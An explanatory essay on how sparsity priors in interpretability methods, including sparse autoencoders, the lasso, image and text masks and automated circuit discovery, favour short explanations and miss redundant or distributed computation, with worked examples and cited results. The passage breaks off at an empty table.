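# How sparsity priors in explanation methods bias which mechanisms researchers discover

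## Sparsity priors and how they choose between explanations

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but a large language model computes billions of them for each word it produces, so any explanation a person can follow has to leave most of them out. Many methods do this by returning the explanation with the fewest parts that still fits the network well enough. A sparsity prior is any built-in preference for explanations with few active or few included parts. The term "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means what an analyst assumes before seeing the data.

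A sparsity prior helps when a network does a job with a few parts, because it steers the search towards them. But a method with a sparsity prior will also tend to return a short explanation when several parts can each do the same job, or when a great many each do a little of it. A reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether it is short because the network uses few parts for the job or because the method favours short explanations.

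### Components, ablation and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each has several attention heads that work in parallel. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately, using a row of neurons. A part's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. A component is any part that a researcher can switch off separately: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or an edge (the connection that carries one part's output to another).

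Researchers switch off, or ablate, a component by replacing its output with zero, its average, or the value it takes on another input, and then look at what changes. The choice of replacement affects the results. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. They got noisy results with zeros, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output, so they used averages instead.

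Researchers can also use ablation to run part of a network alone, by ablating everything else. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that researchers think perform a task. It is faithful if it closely reproduces the full model's behaviour when run alone. It is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the task, which researchers test by removing the circuit and checking whether the model loses the ability to do the task. Wang and colleagues asked that a circuit be faithful, complete and minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts.

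### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Single neurons often make poor units for an explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because models represent more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrates this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, the network stored more than two, because overlapping features interfere with one another only when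 they are active together, which seldom happens with rare features.

If large models do the same, a researcher can hope to recover the features by looking for a big collection of directions of which only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such a collection. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list f of non-negative numbers, one for each direction in a dictionary, and its decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Bricken and colleagues gave most of their attention to a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Training minimises

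loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f),

the squared reconstruction error plus a weight λ times a sparsity term S. With more directions than dimensions, many different lists f rebuild the same x equally well, and the sparsity term settles which of them the SAE reports.

The natural choice for S is L0, the number of non-zero entries in f. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count directly because a count does not change smoothly, so the standard SAE uses L1, the sum of the absolute values. L1 also pushes the values of active latents below their true strength, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In their example, with a single latent, λ = 1 and a true value of 1, the loss (1 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 0.5. Their gated SAE avoids most of this shrinkage by applying the penalty only to the part that determines whether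 a latent is active.

None of this requires the directions to be the units the model actually computes with. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if superposition turned out to be false.

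### Penalties, budgets and searches for the minimum

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed the L1 penalty for linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of predictors. He wanted both better predictions and results that were easier to interpret. When there are many predictors, an analyst often wants a smaller subset with the strongest effects, and L1 helps by setting some weights to exactly zero. He also showed that the penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior. Adding λ times the sum of absolute weights to the regression's error gives the same answer as assuming that each weight comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and then taking the most probable weights given the data. A penalty on squared weights (ridge regression) corresponds to a normal distribution, which lacks the sharp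 peak and almost never yields an exact zero. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat training a sparse autoencoder as an attempt to approximate the lasso in one pass through a shallow network.

A size budget fixes the number of parts directly. In image explanations, it may cap the number of pixels. In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so k is the L0, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes. Someone has to choose k, or a λ that leads to a similar count. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that sparsity is usually a design choice in interpretability, whereas in classical signal recovery it is an unknown property of the data.

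This choice can distort the features an explanation includes, as well as determine how much it leaves out. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with a budget of 11 recovered them exactly. With a budget of 5, the SAE blended features that tend to occur together. Training favored the blends because they gave a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the true features and the same budget. Too large a budget also produced blends, though many latents stayed correct. A sparsity prior can therefore recover the true features exactly when the data are sparse and the budget matches them, but nobody knows the right budget for a real model, and there may not be a single right one. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows from the SAE objective that SAEs assume roughly the same number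 of concepts is active throughout a text. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) add that TopK suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions, while language models seem to represent some concepts in a single direction and others, such as the days of the week, in a plane.

Circuit researchers mostly look for the smallest set of components that is still faithful. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, note the common convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret, then show how much the word "minimal" leaves unspecified. Their toy network takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the XOR of its six parts (1 if an odd number of them are 1). Part v₁ outputs x₂. Parts v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, parts v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

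Hadad and colleagues call the set {v₁, v₂, v₃} locally minimal because it is faithful and removing any one part makes it unfaithful, even though v₁ alone would be enough. The pair {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal because it is faithful and no smaller set within it is; three other pairs are subset-minimal too. Only {v₁} is cardinally minimal, meaning it is the smallest faithful circuit. The weakest notion, quasi-minimality, requires only that at least one part be indispensable, and the entire network of six qualifies. Two researchers could therefore each report a minimal circuit for this network and have no part in common. Practical search algorithms usually remove parts greedily, so they guarantee only the weaker kinds of minimality.

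### Redundant, distributed and dense computation

Computation is redundant when several parts can each do the job alone. For example, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only after an experimenter has ablated the heads that normally do it. Computation is distributed when many parts each supply a small share and no small subset is enough. Ablating one part at a time changes little in either case, but researchers can tell the two apart by ablating all the parts but one. The remaining part still does the job if the computation is redundant, but supplies only its small share if the computation is distributed.

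A latent is dense if it is active on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 10% in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Position in the sentence is plausibly a dense signal, because a model needs it at every token to predict where the full stop goes. If a single direction carries this signal, it is neither redundant nor distributed, but it still uses up one of the limited number of active latents on nearly every token in an SAE with a fixed budget. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether the density comes from the model or from the SAE's training.

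### Sparsity depends on the basis

Whether an activation is sparse depends on the choice of axes. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates of the vector (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). Its length is still 1, but its number of non-zero entries (L0) rises from 1 to 2 and its L1 norm rises from 1 to 1.41.

In some parts of a network, the architecture gives no reason to choose one set of axes over another. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with entirely different coordinates. Neurons differ because an activation function acts on each one separately, which makes their axes special, though features may still not line up with them. An SAE learns its own axes, choosing those in which the data look sparse.

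Circuits depend similarly on the choice of unit. The nodes can be neurons, attention heads or whole layers, and the user chooses the level of detail, as Hadad and colleagues note. A circuit of one head in GPT-2 small has size one if heads are the unit, although that head handles 64 numbers per token.

### Two copies of one signal

Suppose a signal has strength 1 and two components carry identical copies of it. An explanation gives them weights a and b, and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 applies. The method then minimises

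(1 − a − b)² + 0.2(|a| + |b|).

For non-negative weights, the score depends only on the sum a + b and is lowest at a + b = 0.9, because the L1 penalty shrinks the sum by 0.1. The weights (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) all score 0.19. Since L1 does not by itself favour discarding the second copy, the split depends on the optimiser's starting values or rounding errors.

The tie disappears as soon as the copies differ. If the second is 5% weaker, the error term becomes (1 − a − 0.95b)² and the minimum moves to a = 0.9 and b = 0. Increasing b slightly from there would reduce the error at a rate of 0.19 but raise the penalty at a rate of 0.2, so b stays at zero. The explanation therefore assigns nothing to a component that could deliver 95% of the signal. A penalty on squares, 0.2(a² + b²), gives about 0.45 to each of two equal copies, and 0.48 and 0.45 when the second is 5% weaker. A penalty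 on the count of parts is harsher than L1 because it doubles when both copies are used, which rules out the split solution even when the copies are equal.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, wrote that the lasso tends to select one predictor from a highly correlated group and "does not care which one is selected". They also proved that when predictors are identical, L1 permits any split of the total weight between them, whereas any strictly convex penalty, such as the sum of squares, forces equal weights. In their example, genes on the same biological pathway tend to be active together, and a biologist would want the whole group, which the lasso does not reveal. Their elastic net adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty, so that correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together. The L1 penalty is still needed because the squared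 penalty alone keeps every predictor and gives the biologist no shortlist.

SAEs have the same problem. Chaudhry and colleagues generated synthetic data from strongly overlapping directions and found that TopK training left more than 95% of the dictionary permanently inactive at typical sparsity levels. An elastic-net version reduced this to about 41%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a sparsity budget alone does not decide between two kinds of solution. One latent along the direction in which the activations vary most can reconstruct that component exactly, but so can several oblique latents whose other parts cancel. TopK does not penalize activation size, so both solutions are equally good if they fit the budget. Pairs of training runs shared on average 6.4% of their 50 most important latents. L1 favors the single latent for the reason the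 rotated vector showed, since two latents at 45 degrees on either side need a total activation of 1.41 to match one latent with an activation of 1. Adding an L1 term raised the shared portion to 94.9%. Much of this agreement came from the change in the prior, although agreement between runs is often taken as a sign that latents are real.

An explanation that omits a redundant copy of a component can still pass a test of faithfulness, because the chosen component reproduces the signal when run alone. The omission shows up only in a test of completeness, when someone removes the chosen component and the other copy still produces the signal.

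### A hundred small contributions

Now let a hundred components each supply 1% of a signal, and let an explanation pay 0.01 for every component it includes. If it includes m of them, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − m/100)² + 0.01m,

and the minimum is at m = 50. Half the contributors are missing, and nothing in the formula determines which half. If a single component supplies the whole signal, the same price keeps it without difficulty: including it costs 0.01 and removes an error of 1. Double the price to 0.02 and the best explanation of the distributed signal includes no components at all, while the lone component survives any price below 1. Unlike the missing copy, the missing half does leave a trace, because the explanation now reproduces only half of the signal. Whether anyone follows up that trace depends on how much error they are ready to put down to noise.

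Tibshirani simulated cases close to this contrast. In one, all eight predictors had equal, modest effects; in another, one predictor had a large effect and the other seven had none. He compared the lasso with ridge regression and best-subset selection. Best-subset selection looks for the subset of each size that predicts best, and is the closest of the three to a size budget.

| Method | Eight equal effects: median error | Weights set to zero (correct: 0) | One large effect: median error | Weights set to zero (correct: 7) |
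|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best subset | 9.05 | 5.2 | 0.64 | 6.3 |
| Lasso (generalised cross-validation) | 4.87 | 2.3 | 1.02 | 3.9 |
| Ridge | 2.30 | 0 | 3.53 | 0 |

Best-subset selection dropped five of the eight real effects on average in the first setting but performed much better than ridge in the second. The lasso ranked between them in both. Neither kind of prior is better in general, and an analyst who does not know which setting applies cannot tell from the number of zeros, because best-subset selection returned mostly zeros in both.

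Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for SAEs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Their model splits an activation into a fixed cue in one direction, such as the presence of the word "wait" in a passage of reasoning, and a component that varies from passage to passage and spreads over many other directions. They assume a perfect dictionary that contains every direction. The L1 penalty sets any coordinate below λ/2 to zero, and the varying part's coordinates get smaller as it spreads over more directions. With 100 such directions, equal average energy (summed squares) in the two parts and λ = 0.5, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75, while the varying part keeps at most 1.4% of its energy by their bound. They prove a similar result for TopK.

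They describe their theoretical model as simplified and intended as motivation, and their evidence from real networks comes from experiments. Across 22 configurations of models, layers and datasets, they selected latents that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, then inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each latent into text without any reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became active. This fits the theorem but does not show that sparsity is the cause, because selecting latents by how well they separate two kinds of text would favour those that respond to cue words under almost any prior.

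## Image and text masks: one small region where several would do

An input can contain redundant evidence, just as a network can contain redundant components. A photograph of a dog may show both its face and its coat when a classifier needs only one of them to recognize the dog. Many explanation methods look for the smallest part of an input that preserves a prediction when everything else is hidden, or for the smallest part whose removal destroys it. These methods apply a sparsity prior to pixels or words, and they usually return one small part even when several would meet the criterion.

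### A price on area

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set out both searches for image classifiers. They give every pixel a mask value m between 0 and 1. A pixel with value 1 stays as it is, and the method blurs a pixel with value 0 or replaces it with noise or a constant colour. Let f(m) be the classifier's score for the class in question on the masked image. Their "preservation game" minimises

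λ · ‖m‖₁ − f(m),

where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, so that λ is the price of each pixel kept. Their "deletion game" minimises

λ · ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(m),

where λ is the price of each pixel removed.

These objectives alone gave misleading masks. In one photograph, the optimiser lowered the score by drawing sharp artificial patterns in the sky, without masking the pole. Fong and Vedaldi therefore added a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, learned the mask at a low resolution, and shifted it at random by a few pixels during training. The smoothness penalty is a second prior, since it favours compact blobs over scattered pixels. They attributed the method's poor performance on very small objects to the L1 and smoothness terms.

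Fong and Vedaldi tested the deletion game on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the GoogLeNet classifier. The masks picked out the face of a Pekinese dog, the upper half of a truck, and a spoon on a plate of chocolate sauce. They call these "minimally sufficient parts", but the deletion game finds parts whose removal lowers the classifier's score, and such a part may not be enough by itself.

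### Fixed areas and fixed word counts

Two years later, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, gave up the price on area. Score, area and smoothness have no common unit, they argued, so different values of λ produce different masks with no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area at a fraction a of the image and look for the smooth mask of that size with the highest score:

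m_a = argmax f(m), subject to ‖m‖₁ = a × (number of pixels).

They then look for the smallest a at which the score reaches a chosen level, such as the score on the untouched image. They call the resulting mask extremal because no smaller mask reaches that level. In practice the guarantee is approximate, since they tried six areas between 5% and 80% and optimised each mask by gradient descent. Even an exact guarantee would rule out only smaller masks, so a different region of the same size, or a slightly larger one, might also reach the level.

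*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces L2X, a method that trains a second network to choose a fixed number k of features from each input. The features can be words, sentences or image patches. The network learns to maximise the mutual information between the chosen features and the classifier's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Trying every subset would take too long, so L2X trains with a smooth approximation to random sampling and a further network that predicts the classifier's output from the chosen features.

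Chen and colleagues set k to 10 words for film reviews averaging 231 words, and the classifier gave the same verdict on those ten words as on the full review 90.8% of the time. For handwritten 3s and 8s, four patches out of 49 preserved 95.8% of the predictions. Chen and colleagues leave the choice of k to the user. Their optimality proof permits any choice among equally informative subsets, so L2X, like the lasso, does not favour one equally good predictor over another. *GNNExplainer* (2019) applies a similar prior to networks that process graphs, such as molecules, by penalising the total size of a mask over the graph's edges.

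### A dog with a face and a coat

Suppose a dog's face fills 10% of a photograph and its coat fills 30%. A classifier scores the face 0.95 and the coat 0.90, and scores either part 0 when it is hidden. It outputs "dog" if the overall score is at least 0.8. If either part alone is enough, the overall score is the larger of the two.

The smallest sufficient mask keeps only the face. The coat alone would also be sufficient, but it covers three times the area. The smallest destroying mask has to hide both the face and the coat, which together cover 40% of the image, because hiding the face alone lowers the score only to 0.90.

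If the deletion game penalizes masked area, it may return an empty mask when the evidence is redundant, because the penalty for hiding all the evidence can exceed the drop in score. Suppose the penalty for hiding the whole image is λ = 3. Hiding both parts then adds a penalty of 1.2 and lowers the score by only 0.95, so the best mask hides nothing. If the classifier used only the face, the same λ would produce a mask over the face, with a penalty of 0.3.

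A gradient measures how the score responds to a small change in each pixel. Small changes to the coat have no effect while the face has the higher score, so the gradient highlights only the face. A classifier could instead combine the parts smoothly, as 1 − (1 − 0.95)(1 − 0.90) = 0.995. The gradient is then weak for both parts (0.10 for the face score and 0.05 for the coat score), because raising one part's score adds little when the other's is already high.

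The table compares the "larger score" form of this classifier with a classifier that uses only the face and another that needs both parts and so takes the smaller score.

| What the classifier uses | Smallest sufficient mask | Smallest destroying mask | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | Face | Face | Face |
| Either face or coat | Face | Face and coat | Face |
| Both face and coat | Face and coat | Face | Coat |

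An analyst can't tell from a sufficient mask over the face whether the classifier uses only the face or would also accept the coat alone. A destroying mask over the face leaves open whether the classifier uses only the face or needs both the face and the coat. An analyst who computes both masks can tell all three classifiers apart.

### Searching for a second answer

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) designed a search that can find several sufficient input subsets for one decision. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features that keeps the model's output above a threshold when all other features are replaced by average values. To find one, the algorithm repeatedly masks the feature whose removal lowers the output least, until every feature is masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the output passes the threshold. Next, it masks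 that subset and repeats the search on the remaining features, stopping when they can no longer keep the output above the threshold.

If the score is the largest of several functions, each of a separate group of features, the algorithm provably returns each group as a separate set under mild conditions. If the score is the smallest of those functions, it returns one set containing all the groups. For the dog, it would return the face and the coat separately if either were enough for the classifier, and together if both were necessary.

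The subsets cannot overlap, which keeps the search short but hides some alternatives. Suppose a classifier needs the face plus either the coat or the tail. The algorithm might return the face and coat, then stop because the tail alone is not enough, so the tail would never appear in the explanation.

Carter and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts aroma ratings from beer reviews. The subsets had a median length of 3.9% of the text. Most reviews contained one or two separate subsets, and one contained three. They also studied 422 networks that predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and generally found a single subset per sequence. These subsets matched the proteins' known binding patterns more closely than the explanations from rival methods did. This is good evidence for preferring short explanations when the relevant signal is short.

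For photographs, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for several sufficient regions in each image. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 49 patches and ran the VGG classifier on combinations of patches, with the rest blacked out. A region was sufficient if it preserved at least 90% of the classifier's confidence on the full image, and minimal if no smaller region within it did. They searched for these regions with beam search, which builds several combinations in parallel, adding one patch at a time and keeping the best combinations at each step. About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture. Two standard heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, found one that small in only about 50% of the images.

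The paper gives two inconsistent summaries of how many separate regions each image had. One gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image, with two the most common number. The other gives one region for 79% of images, two for 15%, and three or four for 3%, which implies an average of about 1.2. Even by the lower figures, nearly one image in five had at least two separate regions that each preserved the prediction. These figures may be underestimates, because widening the search beam from 3 to 15 combinations reduced the share of images with a single region from 84% to 79%, and every search started from patches that an existing heatmap ranked highly.

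Shitole and colleagues present the regions in a structured attention graph. Each minimal region is at the top, with versions missing one or more patches below it, and every version is labeled with the classifier's confidence. They asked 60 students to predict which of two partly hidden photographs the classifier would score higher. Students who saw the graphs answered 8.6 out of 10 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by the same group, reports that students averaged 57% before seeing the graphs and suggests that single heatmaps may have misled people into focusing on one explanation.

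Showing several regions accounted for only part of the improvement. In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the minimal regions, without the graph beneath them, scored significantly lower than those who saw the full display. The graph shows how confidence changes as patches disappear, which is close to what the questions tested.

### Five per cent of the pixels

Researchers who find a small region that is sufficient for a model's prediction may wrongly conclude that the model uses only that region. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues used backward selection to keep 5% of the pixels in each image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They tested three networks on these pixels, then trained new networks on those pixels alone.

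| Network | Accuracy on full images | On the selected 5% | On a random 5% | New network trained and tested on the selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

Four people who tried to classify a sample of the images reduced to 5% of their pixels got 19.2% right on average. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network classifies an image confidently from pixels that mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average only 9.14% of an image to reach 90% confidence. In an image of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mainly on the plate's outline and the table.

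These experiments show that the networks can classify images from such pixels. The new networks' success also suggests that the pixels carry information about the class, although some of that information may come from how the pixels were selected. Which pixels are kept depends on the class that the original network predicted, so a new network could learn from their positions as well as their colours.

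The experiments do not show that the original networks ignore the rest of the image. Carter and colleagues computed only one subset per image on CIFAR-10, so they could not tell whether the remaining 95% of pixels would also have been enough. The pizza itself might also have been enough. Their results hint at such redundancy, because the ImageNet search often removed the pixels with the strongest gradients first without reducing confidence.

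The subset they found also depended on details of the search, even when the network was the same. For ResNet20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image. Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from how the algorithm broke ties, so they added a tiny amount of random noise to the scores. The pixels then clustered nearer the centre. For ResNet18, a faster gradient-based algorithm found subsets concentrated at the edges, unlike the original algorithm.

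Carter and colleagues reply that every subset passes the threshold when they run it through the network, so the maps are "accurate depictions of what is sufficient". They add that people cannot make sense of the subsets from either algorithm, so the finding of overinterpretation does not depend on which one they use. They are right about sufficiency. The extremal masks of Fong and colleagues likewise show only that no smaller mask will do. But Carter and colleagues go beyond sufficiency when they infer that the model "relies heavily on image backgrounds" because sufficient pixels on ImageNet cluster near the borders. They mapped those pixels with the faster algorithm, which also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10. Their conclusion might still be true, but confirming it would require testing the model on images with the background removed and the object kept.

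### Evidence against the class

A smallest sufficient mask also tends to leave out evidence against the prediction, because including it adds area and lowers the score. On CIFAR-10, all three networks were on average slightly more confident on the selected 5% than on the full images. In one of Fong and colleagues' examples, 15% of a photograph of a porcupine scored higher than the whole photograph. The network must have been responding to something in the other 85%, but the mask doesn't show what.

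Adding pixels to a sufficient set can change the label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a small set of pixels is enough for a classifier to output "ladybug", its label for the whole image. Adding 20 more pixels from the same image changes the output to a kind of newt. Fong and colleagues found that the score rose steadily with mask size in 98.45% of ImageNet images. The two findings are compatible because Fong and colleagues compared the best mask of each size, whereas the ladybug example adds particular pixels to an existing set.

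### Recent work on multiple explanations

Some recent methods are designed to find several sufficient regions in an image. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) starts from the finding that an image often has several minimal sufficient regions, and uses beam search to collect as many as it can. Other methods return a single set of pixels and acknowledge its limits. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes that computing an exact minimal set is intractable. Its sets are sufficient but only approximately minimal, and the classifier sometimes labels them with very low confidence.

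Another remedy is to require necessity as well as sufficiency. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) defines a complete explanation as a minimal set with both properties. If necessary means that hiding the set changes the label, the complete explanation for the dog is the face and coat together. This includes the part that the smallest sufficient mask left out. But the complete explanation is the same whether the classifier accepts either part alone or needs both, so an analyst still needs separate sufficient subsets to tell these cases apart.

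### Inputs and mechanisms

Fong and Vedaldi distinguish what a network has learned to do from how it does it, and their masks mainly help answer the first question. Carter, Mueller and colleagues state that their subsets indicate the information a model uses and do not summarise its internal operations. A mask over the dog's face could come from a network with one face detector, two detectors that can each do the job alone, or detection spread over thousands of neurons. Hiding the face removes the input in all three cases, so no experiment on pixels alone can count the detectors.

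Researchers can apply the same kind of mask inside the network, to its channels (the separate maps of activations that a layer produces) or to the edges between its components. Fong and colleagues masked channels in a layer of GoogLeNet, and in one example keeping 25 of the 528 was enough to match the original class score. That result describes the network's interior, but it doesn't show whether a different 25 would have worked as well.

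## Redundant paths: why pruning keeps one branch of two

Automated circuit discovery searches a network's edges much as a mask search searches an image's pixels. A researcher picks a task, and an algorithm removes edges as long as the remaining network gives nearly the same output. If two paths can each do the task alone, removing either one barely changes the output, so the algorithm tends to remove one of them.

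### The indirect-object task

Many of these experiments use the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues studied by hand in GPT-2 small. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted version replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so no name is repeated and the prompt no longer favors "Mary" over "John".

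To remove an edge, the algorithm runs the model on the original (clean) prompt but gives that edge the value it had on the corrupted prompt. This is called noising, and it tests whether the edge is necessary. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that both tests find only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Neither test will detect a component that treats John and Alice alike, even if the model depends on it.

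### Three ways to prune

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, a greedy search that starts with the whole network and works back from the output. At each component, ACDC corrupts the incoming edges one at a time and measures the rise in KL divergence, which is how much the pruned network's predictions differ from the full model's. If the rise is below a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise it restores the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

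Because τ applies to each removal separately, small losses can add up. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on the language model Pythia-1.4b with τ at about 0.0006. The search removed more than 97% of the 80,581 edges, and the remaining circuit had a divergence of 0.50, roughly 800 times the threshold. ACDC could remove a distributed computation in this way if cutting each of its edges raises the divergence by less than τ.

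ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Edge Attribution Patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Each edge gets the score

|(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e|,

where e is the edge's value and L is a measure of success, such as the gap between the model's scores for the two names. The formula multiplies the change in the edge by the slope of L at the clean run. EAP then keeps the k edges with the highest scores, so k is a size budget. KL divergence cannot serve as L here, because it is at its minimum in the intact model and every slope is zero.

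On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores matched the true effects of corrupting each edge only weakly (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be perfect). On average, EAP still recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC did. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to non-linear steps later in the network and reduce it by adding a curvature term for each component.

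*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns a mask z between 0 and 1 for each edge. The edge then carries z times its clean value plus (1 − z) times its corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise the KL divergence plus an L0 sparsity penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. To make the penalty trainable, Edge Pruning samples each mask from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones, so that the expected number of nonzero masks changes smoothly. Rounding the masks at the end gives the circuit.

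Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges on a version of the indirect-object task with many sentence templates. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, which is good evidence that pruning works when there is a single short mechanism.

Researchers differ on how much they claim about the circuit they find. Heimersheim and Nanda write that they typically test only whether a circuit is sufficient and do not claim to have found the smallest one. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) extends learned masks down to single neurons and defines the goal as the smallest subgraph whose loss stays within a tolerance.

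### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, a component B is active only if all its inputs are. In an OR gate, any one active input is enough. In an ADDER gate, B's output is the sum of its inputs. An OR gate is the purest case of redundancy, and an ADDER gate with many small inputs would be a distributed computation.

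Each gate is built in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, A₁ and A₂. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER, where A₂ outputs 1.5. Corrupting a head sets its output to 0. The next layer takes the sum of the heads' outputs, x, and computes max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and max(0, x) for ADDER.

| Gate | Both heads clean | A₁ corrupted | A₂ corrupted | Both corrupted |
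|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Under noising, a greedy search of the OR gate starts with both heads clean and B = 1. It corrupts A₁, finds that B is still 1, and leaves A₁ corrupted. When it corrupts A₂, B falls to 0, so it keeps A₂. A search that tries A₂ first keeps A₁ instead. Conmy and colleagues had already reported that ACDC finds only one input to an OR gate. The researcher chooses the order in which ACDC tries edges, and that order affected the results on one of Conmy and colleagues' tasks.

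Under denoising, the search starts with both heads corrupted and B = 0. Restoring A₁ raises B to 1, so the search adds A₁ to the circuit and corrupts it again before testing A₂. Restoring A₂ also raises B to 1, so the search adds A₂ too. Denoising fails on AND gates instead. Restoring A₁ alone leaves B at 0, so the search excludes A₁ from the circuit but keeps it clean. Restoring A₂ then raises B to 1, so the search adds only A₂.

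EAP misses both branches of the OR gate under noising. In the clean run x is 2, where the OR function is flat, so both slopes and both scores are zero. A better approximation would not help, because corrupting A₁ alone has no effect. ACDC finds one branch only because it leaves A₁ corrupted while it tests A₂, whereas EAP scores each head with the other intact. Zhang and Wang note that changing several components together introduces interaction terms that their correction omits, and that the number of calculations needed to compute these terms would grow with the square of the number of components.

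Learned masks keep one branch because keeping both edges doubles the L0 penalty, as keeping two copies of one signal did. According to Chen and colleagues, the masks' starting values determine which branch survives.

| Method | OR, noising | OR, denoising | AND, noising | AND, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
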